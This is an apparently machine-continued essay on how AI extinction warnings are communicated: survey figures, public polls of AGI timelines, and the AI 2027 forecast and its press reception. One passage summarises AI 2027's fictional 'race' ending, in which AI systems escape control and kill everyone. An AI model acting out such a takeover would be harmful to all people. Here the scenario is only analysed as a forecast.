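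In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris and Raskin warned that companies were releasing chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, including children, before anyone knew what the systems could do. They said they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse". They proposed that developers check who their customers are and pay for the damage if a model leaks. They also wanted a televised discussion between the heads of the labs and safety experts, like the one that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched.

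Harris and Raskin considered why their message might not last. Raskin described explaining image generators to reporters, who nodded along and then asked which database the pictures came from. He compared their minds to a rubber band that stretches and then snaps back. Harris predicted that the same would happen to the audience once they went home and read ordinary news about chatbots, and both men noticed it in themselves. If they are right, a single talk can make people feel urgency for an evening, but sustaining it is a separate problem.

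Raskin said that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that humans would become figureheads and the side with more computing power would win. That explanation is too vague to judge right or wrong, but anyone who remembered only the phrase could call it a false alarm once the next election took place. By November 2025 Harris had also given a timeframe, calling the next two years critical in an interview (The Singju Post, 2025).

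### How a survey answer became a plane crash

The best-known line in "The AI Dilemma" is that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. Harris asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing with everyone on board.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. One group of respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%, so half of them said 10% or more. Harris's arithmetic was therefore correct, but several qualifications were missing.

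The "AI researchers" were the minority who replied to the survey, and only some of them were asked this question. It covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and disempowerment, though terrible, might leave people alive. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcomes from AI for any reason, and their median was 5%, lower than the first group's median. A broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one, so the difference suggests that these researchers, like those who gave dates for human-level AI, had no settled number in mind.

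The plane comparison then added details that were not in the survey. A passenger risks her life on today's flight, but the respondents' estimates had no time limit. Aircraft engineers know their plane and have data on thousands of earlier flights. The researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built, and most of them did not work at the companies closest to building one.

Much of this loss was avoidable. NBC's interview with the pair, which *Video Link* transcribes, used the same image of a plane. But the presenter, Lester Holt, said that "nearly half" of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI could "eventually" lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. When he asked Raskin for his own estimate, Raskin said he didn't know. Holt's version kept the qualifications, was only a few words longer than Harris's, and was still alarming, so Harris gained little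 by dropping them and gave critics an easy target.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers who studied bias, surveillance and misinformation objected to the warnings of 2023, arguing that speculation about future machines drew attention away from the harm existing systems were doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic who had read the popular books on superintelligence remarked that their wonderful stories make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

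Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups only in subject.

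The headlines about catastrophe made participants rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, they also made participants rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The result most favourable to the critics came from the second study, in which these headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That effect fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third and largest study.

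In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. Surprisingly, they rated the two about equally serious if they did happen. Both ratings may have reached the top of the scale, or people may not really picture a catastrophe when they tick a box about it. Reading five headlines did not make existential risk their main worry.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments to support a general reply that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others. This seems right for members of the public, but the critics were also complaining about journalists, funders and legislators, whose time and money are limited. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between deepfakes and extinction, even if voters worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study committees, and their claim in the University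 of Zurich's announcement is suitably modest. They say that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The distraction argument also assumes that talk of extinction holds people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that such talk has not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, it can hardly have distracted the public from much else.

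### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics also say, as Hoes and Gilardi note, that warnings of extinction serve the interests of technology companies. A firm that says its product could end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. If the government responds by requiring licences, large firms can afford them more easily than small ones. Discussing extinction also lets chief executives avoid questions about copyright.

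The theory explains some speakers much better than others. Good, Bostrom and Hawking had no AI product to sell. Hinton quit his job at Google and made a point of saying the company had acted responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have been promoting it or retaliating against it. Frightening customers is also an odd way to sell most products.

A warning is most credible when the speaker loses something by giving it, or asks for a rule that would hurt her own company at least as much as its rivals. It is also more credible if she said the same before she had a stake, says the same in private, and acts accordingly. By these standards, the company leaders who signed the one-sentence statement provided very little evidence either way, because signing committed them to nothing. Sam Altman's request to the US Senate that May for licences on powerful AI was more specific, but it suited OpenAI as well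 as the public. Musk signed the letter calling for a pause in the same month that he registered a new AI company, xAI, and someone who is behind loses little by calling for everyone to stop.

These signs mattered again in 2026, when more insiders came forward. But a speaker's motives don't show whether the danger is real, just as Kurzweil's didn't show whether his dates were right. A listener should therefore give company leaders' warnings little weight in either direction and see whether people with nothing to sell agree.

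### When urgency sounds like consensus

Some people who took the danger seriously were uneasy about how well the warnings of 2023 had worked. They noticed that friends and colleagues outside the field had come away believing that experts expected catastrophe within a few years. Most experts had not said this. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the newest available that spring, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060. Hinton's range was much earlier, but it was one man's guess. Neither the pause letter nor the one-sentence statement gave a date. The impression came from the tone, the famous names and the demand for immediate action.

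The uneasy insiders feared a backlash if dangerous AI turned out to be more than ten years away. By 2028 people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms, and they would laugh at the memory of everyone agreeing that AI was about to kill them. Politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue would be reluctant to do it again, possibly just as the real danger approached. The insiders therefore wanted campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, that it could well be more than a decade away, and that the work had to begin anyway because it would take a long time. They also advised against picking fights with researchers who studied present harms, since those researchers might later seem to have been right.

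Others in the field thought this fear was overdone. They argued that even if transformative AI were twenty or thirty years away, the systems of 2033 would be so impressive that few people would mock a warning from 2023. That is plausible, but an impressive system is not necessarily dangerous. Someone who uses an excellent assistant every day for ten years and never sees it harm anybody has some reason to think the warnings were wrong.

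## What the public expects of AI, and how high it ranks the issue, 2017 to 2025

In several surveys since 2017, ordinary people expected advanced AI sooner than AI researchers did, but there is little sign that they treated it as a pressing problem. This suggests that their calm doesn't come mainly from thinking powerful AI is decades away, and that bringing their dates into line with the experts' would not be enough to convey urgency.

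In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. According to GovAI (2019), they registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports the answers about timelines. Participants read that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist when machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Their median estimates of the chance that HLMI would exist were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers in the same way that AI Impacts had combined researchers' forecasts, the public's date for a 50% chance was 2026, 35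 years earlier than the researchers' 2061. Participants with degrees in computer science or engineering gave slightly lower estimates, with a median of 50% for 2028.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh found the same pattern when he compared AI experts with readers of a news article about AI. The readers' median date for a 50% chance was 2039, and the experts' was 2061.

### The same question narrows the gap

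The public and the researchers had answered different questions. AI Impacts asked researchers about machines that could outperform human workers at every task, while GovAI asked the public about machines that could outperform the median person at almost every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained their result. They thought the gap between the two groups' answers was too large, and they had found a similar result in a July 2017 pilot survey, which they said used the researchers' definition.

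Neither reason is convincing. In the same survey of researchers, asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date by about 77 years, so wording could easily account for 35 years. And the definition GovAI prints for its pilot describes systems that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much lower bar than the researchers' definition of beating every worker at everything.

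The public and experts largely agree when they answer the same question. Meikle's participants answered a question from an expert survey, and the date they gave for even odds was only about five years earlier than the experts' date. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same three written scenarios of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

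Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants divided 100% among the slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios. The 401 members of the public gave them an average of 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%, and the economists gave 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The public thought rapid progress slightly more likely than the economists did, but the two groups' answers were nowhere near 35 years apart.

These respondents were not typical members of the public. Karger and colleagues recruited them from an online panel and paid them $30 or $40 for a survey that took eight hours on average. They also received background information and historical data, which few poll respondents have. Still, their answers are the best evidence here of what non-experts think after reading a definition and having time to consider it. On these results, the public's forecast dates are not much earlier than the experts', and they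 are no later.

### Two years away, or never

The shortest timelines come from Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), a nationally representative American survey run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and animals. In 2023, the median participant expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute deliberately left these terms undefined to record what people took them to mean.

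The order is strange, since specialists usually think of AGI as AI at about human level. Someone new to the term might reasonably take "general" to mean "for general use", which already described ChatGPT. Forecasters can produce equally odd results. In December 2023, forecasts on separate Metaculus questions implied superintelligence in 2028 and general AI in 2032, because the questions used different standards for what counted.

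The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, commissioned a poll that defined its terms. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of the 2,000 American adults surveyed expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman AI" within five. Participants could also answer that such systems already existed, and the institute does not say whether the 49% figures include people who gave that answer.

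*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a presentation by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that the definitions given to participants included a potentially persuasive claim, that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks". Few participants seem to have believed this, since the firm reports that few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The firm describes the public's timeline for superhuman AI as "much longer" than for expert-level AI, while the institute, using the same poll, calls it "slightly farther off".

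Swedes gave very different answers. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 adults, drawn from a random sample of the population, conducted between June and October 2024. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to computers and robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28.4% said it would, and they then chose a range of years.

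Most Swedes in Fors Connolly and colleagues' survey thought AI would never do every job. Among the minority who thought it would, the most common estimate was 6 to 10 years, and the median fell between 11 and 15. Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their summary that respondents expected AGI after more than 20 years, but their own table shows that only about a fifth of this minority chose that answer.

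| Survey | What people were asked about | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | A probability for each of three dates | 54% by 2028 |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | AGI and superintelligence, undefined | Years from now | 2 years and 5 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | AI that does all types of jobs as well as humans | Yes or no, then a range of years | 13% within ten years, 72% never |
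| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | AI that matches skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | A range of years, after reading a description | 49% within two years |
| Karger and colleagues, 2025–26 | AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 | 100% divided among three scenarios | 18% |

### What the form of the question does

A yes-or-no question can make a doubtful public look certain. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 40% chance that AI will ever do every job. A pollster who asks them for a probability will get an average of 40%, but one who asks whether it will happen will hear "no" from all 100 and report that nobody expects it. GovAI asked for probabilities and the Swedish team asked a yes-or-no question, so their results may differ more than the opinions behind them do.

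The Swedish question also set a higher standard for AI, because "all types of jobs" includes nursing and plumbing. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that this wording made their respondents more sceptical. Researchers also give much later dates when AI Impacts asks them about all occupations. Swedes may also be more doubtful than Americans, but none of these surveys asked both groups the same question.

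Results also change when a survey lets people answer "not sure". AI Impacts lists a 2018 survey by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which asked about 2,000 people how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years. Nineteen per cent said very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 23% not very likely, while 25% were not sure. All 2,000 participants in GovAI's survey that year gave a percentage for HLMI, though presumably many of them were also unsure.

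Some people also agree with a survey statement however it is worded. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposing such regulation, which adds up to 108%.

### Soon, but not near the top

Zhang and Dafoe also asked their participants about 15 global risks, and most of the risks got ratings from about 600 people each. In GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, participants rated "harmful consequences of AI" and harm from synthetic biology as the least likely, both at an average of 45%. They rated natural disasters as the most likely at 69%, followed by cyber attacks at 68%. AI also had the second-lowest expected impact, just above failure to address climate change.

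On average, Americans in 2018 gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving within ten years and thought harm from AI less likely than terrorism, a recession or a food crisis. These views are compatible, because someone who expects HLMI to be useful has no reason to count it as a danger. When GovAI asked about the long-run effect of HLMI, 34% expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. More than a quarter expected it to be good, and 18% did not know.

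These ratings are only a rough guide to salience, because nobody had to choose one risk over another. Rating items one at a time can hide people's priorities almost completely. When participants judged 13 problems in governing AI, from surveillance to an arms race with China, they rated all of them important, and the average scores ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62. A legislator could learn very little from these scores about what to do first.

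Later polls show the same mixture of alarm and calm. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 48% were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Another American poll from that spring asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and an estimated 72% worried little or not at all. AIMS respondents were reacting to a catastrophe named in the question, whereas respondents to the other poll had to recall whether AI had been on their minds.

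There is much less evidence on how people rank AI against other issues than on when they expect it. Bryson Gillette's poll asked almost entirely about AI, so it cannot show whether people who were very concerned about AI were more concerned about something else, such as rent. By 2026 AI had risen in at least one comparison. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Eileen Zhang and Natalie Johnson, reports that just over a third of people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

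### Why an early date might not worry anyone

Many people may have no date in mind until a pollster asks for one. In 2018 half of GovAI's participants put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 between 30% and 70%. That range is centred on 50%, which is a natural answer for somebody with no idea.

An experiment in the same survey supports this. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs, and randomly assigned respondents a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period at all. The period made no detectable difference to the answers (p = 0.219), and about a quarter of every group said they did not know. People with a picture of how AI will develop would probably expect it to affect jobs differently in 10 years and in 50. If respondents pay little attention to the number of years, a warning built around a year may have little effect on them.

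A guess can still be reasonable. AI researchers also seem to work out their dates on the spot, since their answers change with the phrasing of the question, and Karger and colleagues' participants ended up close to the economists after hours of thought. But people are unlikely to change their plans because of a number they made up seconds earlier.

Another possibility is that people may have something less capable in mind than the pollster does. GovAI's definition of HLMI gave the example of the "subtle common-sense questions" that travel agents ask, and participants who mainly remembered that example could have been picturing a good booking assistant. Their feelings about HLMI fit this reading. When asked whether they supported developing it, 29% neither supported nor opposed it and 12% did not know. Those shares are surprisingly high if participants understood that HLMI would probably outperform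 them at their own jobs.

The Chicago Fed results suggest that a fuller description does not necessarily make the future look more dramatic. The public gave a 59% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet its median forecast for annual economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4%, the same as the recent average. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast was still only 3.5%. The economists' forecasts were almost the same, and they cited reasons such as slow adoption and infrastructure shortages. It is therefore defensible to expect both very capable machines and a fairly normal economy, and people who do can believe such machines will arrive soon without feeling much urgency.

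People may also believe the predicted date and fear the result, but see nothing they can do about it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 57% of Americans thought expert-level AI should never be developed, or at least not until developers could prove it safe and controllable. Yet 75% expected someone to develop it, which means that a large number expected something they did not want. Only 15% thought technical obstacles or the government would prevent it.

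That is weaker evidence of helplessness than it looks, since most people expect to pay taxes they dislike and still argue about them at elections. People readily support remedies when pollsters offer them. In the AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause and 63% a ban on AGI smarter than humans. Karger and colleagues' participants favoured worker retraining and a job guarantee, though only 13.7% of the economists supported the guarantee. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe by the Seismic Foundation, a campaigning non-profit, identified five groups that the foundation considered close to taking civic action on AI. People may lack something they can do themselves, since none of these remedies is in an individual's power. But telling a pollster that one supports a ban takes no effort, so these answers don't prove that anyone was ready to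 act.

There is stronger evidence that people are guessing or picturing a milder kind of AI than that they feel helpless, though each explanation probably applies to some people. Better information about dates could help those who are guessing. Those who picture a booking assistant need a clearer account of what the AI would do, and those who feel helpless need something they can do.

Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily. If people have a specific date in mind, the median answer of five years to superintelligence in 2023 should have fallen to about three by 2025, unless news about AI had changed their minds. If the answer is still five years, most people probably don't have a date in mind. The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS in 2025, which makes this comparison possible for the population as a whole. Asking the same people twice would be better,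 because individual guesses would vary even if the median stayed the same.

A pollster could test for milder meanings by asking people who expect AGI in two years whether they also expect to have the same job in five. Testing whether helplessness keeps AI low on people's lists requires an experiment. Researchers could tell half the participants about a bill their representative will soon vote on, then ask everyone to rank AI against other issues. If helplessness is a cause, the group told about the bill should rank AI higher, because they have learned of something they can do.

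The easiest check would be to compare two groups in the answers Bryson Gillette already has: people who expect expert-level AI within two years and people who expect it in more than twenty. If both groups are equally concerned, persuading the second group to expect it as soon as the first does would probably not make them feel more urgency.

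## Naming a year: AI 2027 and the cost of missed dates

Most of the warnings of 2023 came without a date. From 2024 onwards, several people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies named one, usually 2027 or close to it. The date brought their warnings a great deal of attention. It also gave the public a simple way to judge the forecasters, though one that may be unfair if a forecast was reasonable when they made it.

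### Straight lines and a country of geniuses

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power behind the largest models grew about threefold a year and that better algorithms tripled what developers could get out of it, for combined growth of about tenfold a year. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this growth had taken OpenAI's models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a bright secondary-school pupil. Aschenbrenner expected another jump of that size by 2027, which would produce systems able to do the work of an AI researcher.

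As in Kurzweil's argument, the last step depends on judgement, because there is no unit for measuring the difference between a preschooler and a school pupil.

Aschenbrenner also put national security first. He wanted the US government to protect the labs' secrets and reach superintelligence before China, and critics said this would encourage an arms race. People who believe superintelligence is near may be as likely to speed up its development as to slow it down.

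Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar date in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By this he meant millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

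Anthropic's wording about its AGI timeline went from "could" to "expect" within five months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear what probability Anthropic has in mind, because only some of its statements imply more than 50%. Redwood expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It thought that by early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading AI companies.

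Progress since then has probably been faster. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model in autumn 2026 told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. People tend to exaggerate such gains, but even after a large correction, their productivity would have more than doubled. Amodei may still miss his date, but by less than a careful sceptic expected.

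### A story told month by month

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which its five authors published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

Kokotajlo owed part of his audience to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI that he published in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, his co-author on AI 2027, joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed the exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China about eighteen months earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Alexander was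 not a neutral judge, but Kokotajlo's predictions were specific enough for readers to check the list themselves, unlike a forecast such as "within a generation".

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through a few long periods in 2025 and 2026, and then month by month through 2027. That year, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research. They pass the human level around mid-year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Chinese spies steal the leading American model, and both countries neglect safety to stay ahead. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, things go better, though a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power. When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced the scenario on a forum, they recommended reading it on its website, where a dashboard updates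 its statistics as the reader scrolls.

AI 2027 began as a story that ran to mid-2025. Its writers asked what would come next and continued in this way until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. They said their goal was predictive accuracy and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

Eli Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that adding detail to a forecast has a drawback. A specific statement gives people something to examine, but it is less likely to be true than a vague one. If a story contains twelve developments, each with a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has only a 28% chance of coming true. Yet psychologists have known since the 1980s that readers often find a claim more believable when it is more detailed. A month-by-month story is therefore a good way to make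 a possibility feel real, but it conveys the likelihood poorly.

### Why 2027?

The year in the title was at or near the authors' mode, the year they considered most likely. Their medians were later. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the work began but had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander wrote in the launch post that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

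The mode and median of an AGI forecast can differ because AGI can arrive only a few years before the most likely year but many decades after it. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 70% chance that AGI will not exist by the end of it.

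Friendly critics asked why the team had not chosen 2029 or 2030, which would have been closer to the middle of its estimates and kept the warning useful for longer. The team argues that any year well inside the plausible range is acceptable if they are open about its status. They explained it in a footnote on the front page and in interviews, and in November 2025 they added a sentence to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". By then, however, most people who had heard of *AI 2027* had probably not read its footnotes.

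The title helped the scenario reach a wide audience. The New York Times covered it, and 80,000 Hours made a half-hour video about it that drew millions of views on YouTube. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in May 2025 when he discussed the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Very few forecasts by small non-profits reach a vice president. But the rivalry with China was the part of the scenario that already fitted his government's views, and official attention did not lead to the slowdown that the more hopeful ending depends on.

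### The dates move out, then in

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of both men's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The earliest entries were reconstructed from partial records.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
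|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his date later in July 2025, after the team corrected errors in its model and evidence appeared that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it again in November because of early results from a new model. These delays of two to four years are small compared with the earlier change in Kokotajlo's median, which moved about four decades closer between 2018 and 2022.

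In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates for an "automated coder" back towards the present. The term means an AI so valuable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's newer measurements showed time horizons growing faster than he had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered his guess at the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

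The largest change came on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would already be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

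If forecasters follow the evidence, nobody should be able to tell in advance which way their next revision will go. Large swings are still a reason for caution, because a date that moves three years on one report, even one as unusual as METR's, was never very firm. Mowshowitz is more critical and thinks people who had listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress should have made much of this change months earlier.

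### What the newspapers made of it

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had longer timelines. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the articles contained substantial errors. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, so the difference between the two statistics looked like a revised forecast. They also attributed dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo when those dates came from Lifland's settings.

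Comparing the mode with the median did the most damage. Antena 3, which relayed the Guardian's article to Romanian readers, set the old 2027 date for fully autonomous coding beside a new 2034 date for superintelligence. A reader could easily take this for a seven-year delay, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. Antena 3 did mention that 2027 had been only the most likely date and that some of the team expected a later one.

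The Croatian outlet Bug claimed in the headline of *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. He had not predicted this, since even in the AI 2027 ending where everyone dies, they die in the 2030s. Bug added in a sub-heading that nobody was predicting destruction by AI any more, apparently because the new forecast gave no date for it.

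Marcus announced that the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Marcus is right that a story this detailed was always very unlikely to come true exactly as written, and he had criticised it from the start. But he also said that AGI is not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". That is a dated forecast too, and he made it with more confidence than *AI 2027* expressed in its own.

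The scenario was therefore seen as a failed prediction some two years before the end of 2027. The story reversed in November 2026, when *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the former OpenAI researcher had changed his position and that a super AI researcher might come next year. The article was careful in places, explaining that METR's figure for the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and that AI's 80% share of the speed-up was a guess. Yet its one-line summary put the change in the forecast at five months, which was how far AI-driven acceleration had got ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved by about three years.

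In Sweden, Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* led with terror and the loss of control over the future. The forecasters gave broad, overlapping date ranges throughout, but someone who read only headlines would have learned in April 2025 that the end was near, in January 2026 that it was no longer expected, and in November that it was expected again.

### Grading the story against reality

*AI 2027* contained many numerical predictions, so its authors could check them against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, estimated how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario. It put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate the authors raised to about 75% in July.

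OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in AI 2027's scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. AI also sped up AI research much less than predicted, partly because the forecast started from too high an estimate of the existing speed-up.

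AI 2027 has the transition from automated coding to superintelligence take up all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors thought it would probably come somewhat later than that, because companies could not keep adding computing power and staff as fast as before.

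The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of research, which drives the scenario's plot, had reached only 17% of the prediction. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's figure, and customers presumably pay for abilities they can use. The objection was good at the time but is weaker after METR's report, since research speed-up is now the measure on which the group thinks reality is ahead of the scenario.

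Naam makes a newer objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that real work is messier than the benchmarks. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend would suggest. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released anything comparable, while METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Naam's findings and METR's assessment could both be right if the companies differ, or if AI helps with research in ways other than completing longer tasks.

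By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the overall pace at 70 to 90% of that in AI 2027. They said their biggest error was their prediction of AI's public salience. AI 2027, the most widely read warning of 2025, has AI rising quickly up the public's list of concerns, but the survey they had chosen to track this showed no rise. They suspect they picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before.

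### How much trust a quiet year should cost

Suppose a listener gives even odds that a forecaster is well calibrated or an alarmist. Events he calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time if he is well calibrated, but only 2% of the time if he is an alarmist. He says there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of a certain year, and the year ends without AGI.

A calibrated forecaster would see a quiet year 70% of the time after such a forecast, and an alarmist 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new probability that he is calibrated is

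0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 42%

Her trust should fall only from 50% to about 42%, because a quiet year was likely either way. If she heard the forecast as 90%, a calibrated forecaster would have had a quiet year only 10% of the time, and the same calculation gives

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 9%

The forecaster, the event and the outcome are the same in both cases. He loses most of his credibility in the second only because the number had changed by the time it reached her.

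The loss carries over to his next warning. If he again announces a 30% chance, the first listener should put the real chance at about 14%, and the second at under 5%, because he may be an alarmist. Someone might buy insurance against a 14% chance of disaster but not against a 5% chance.

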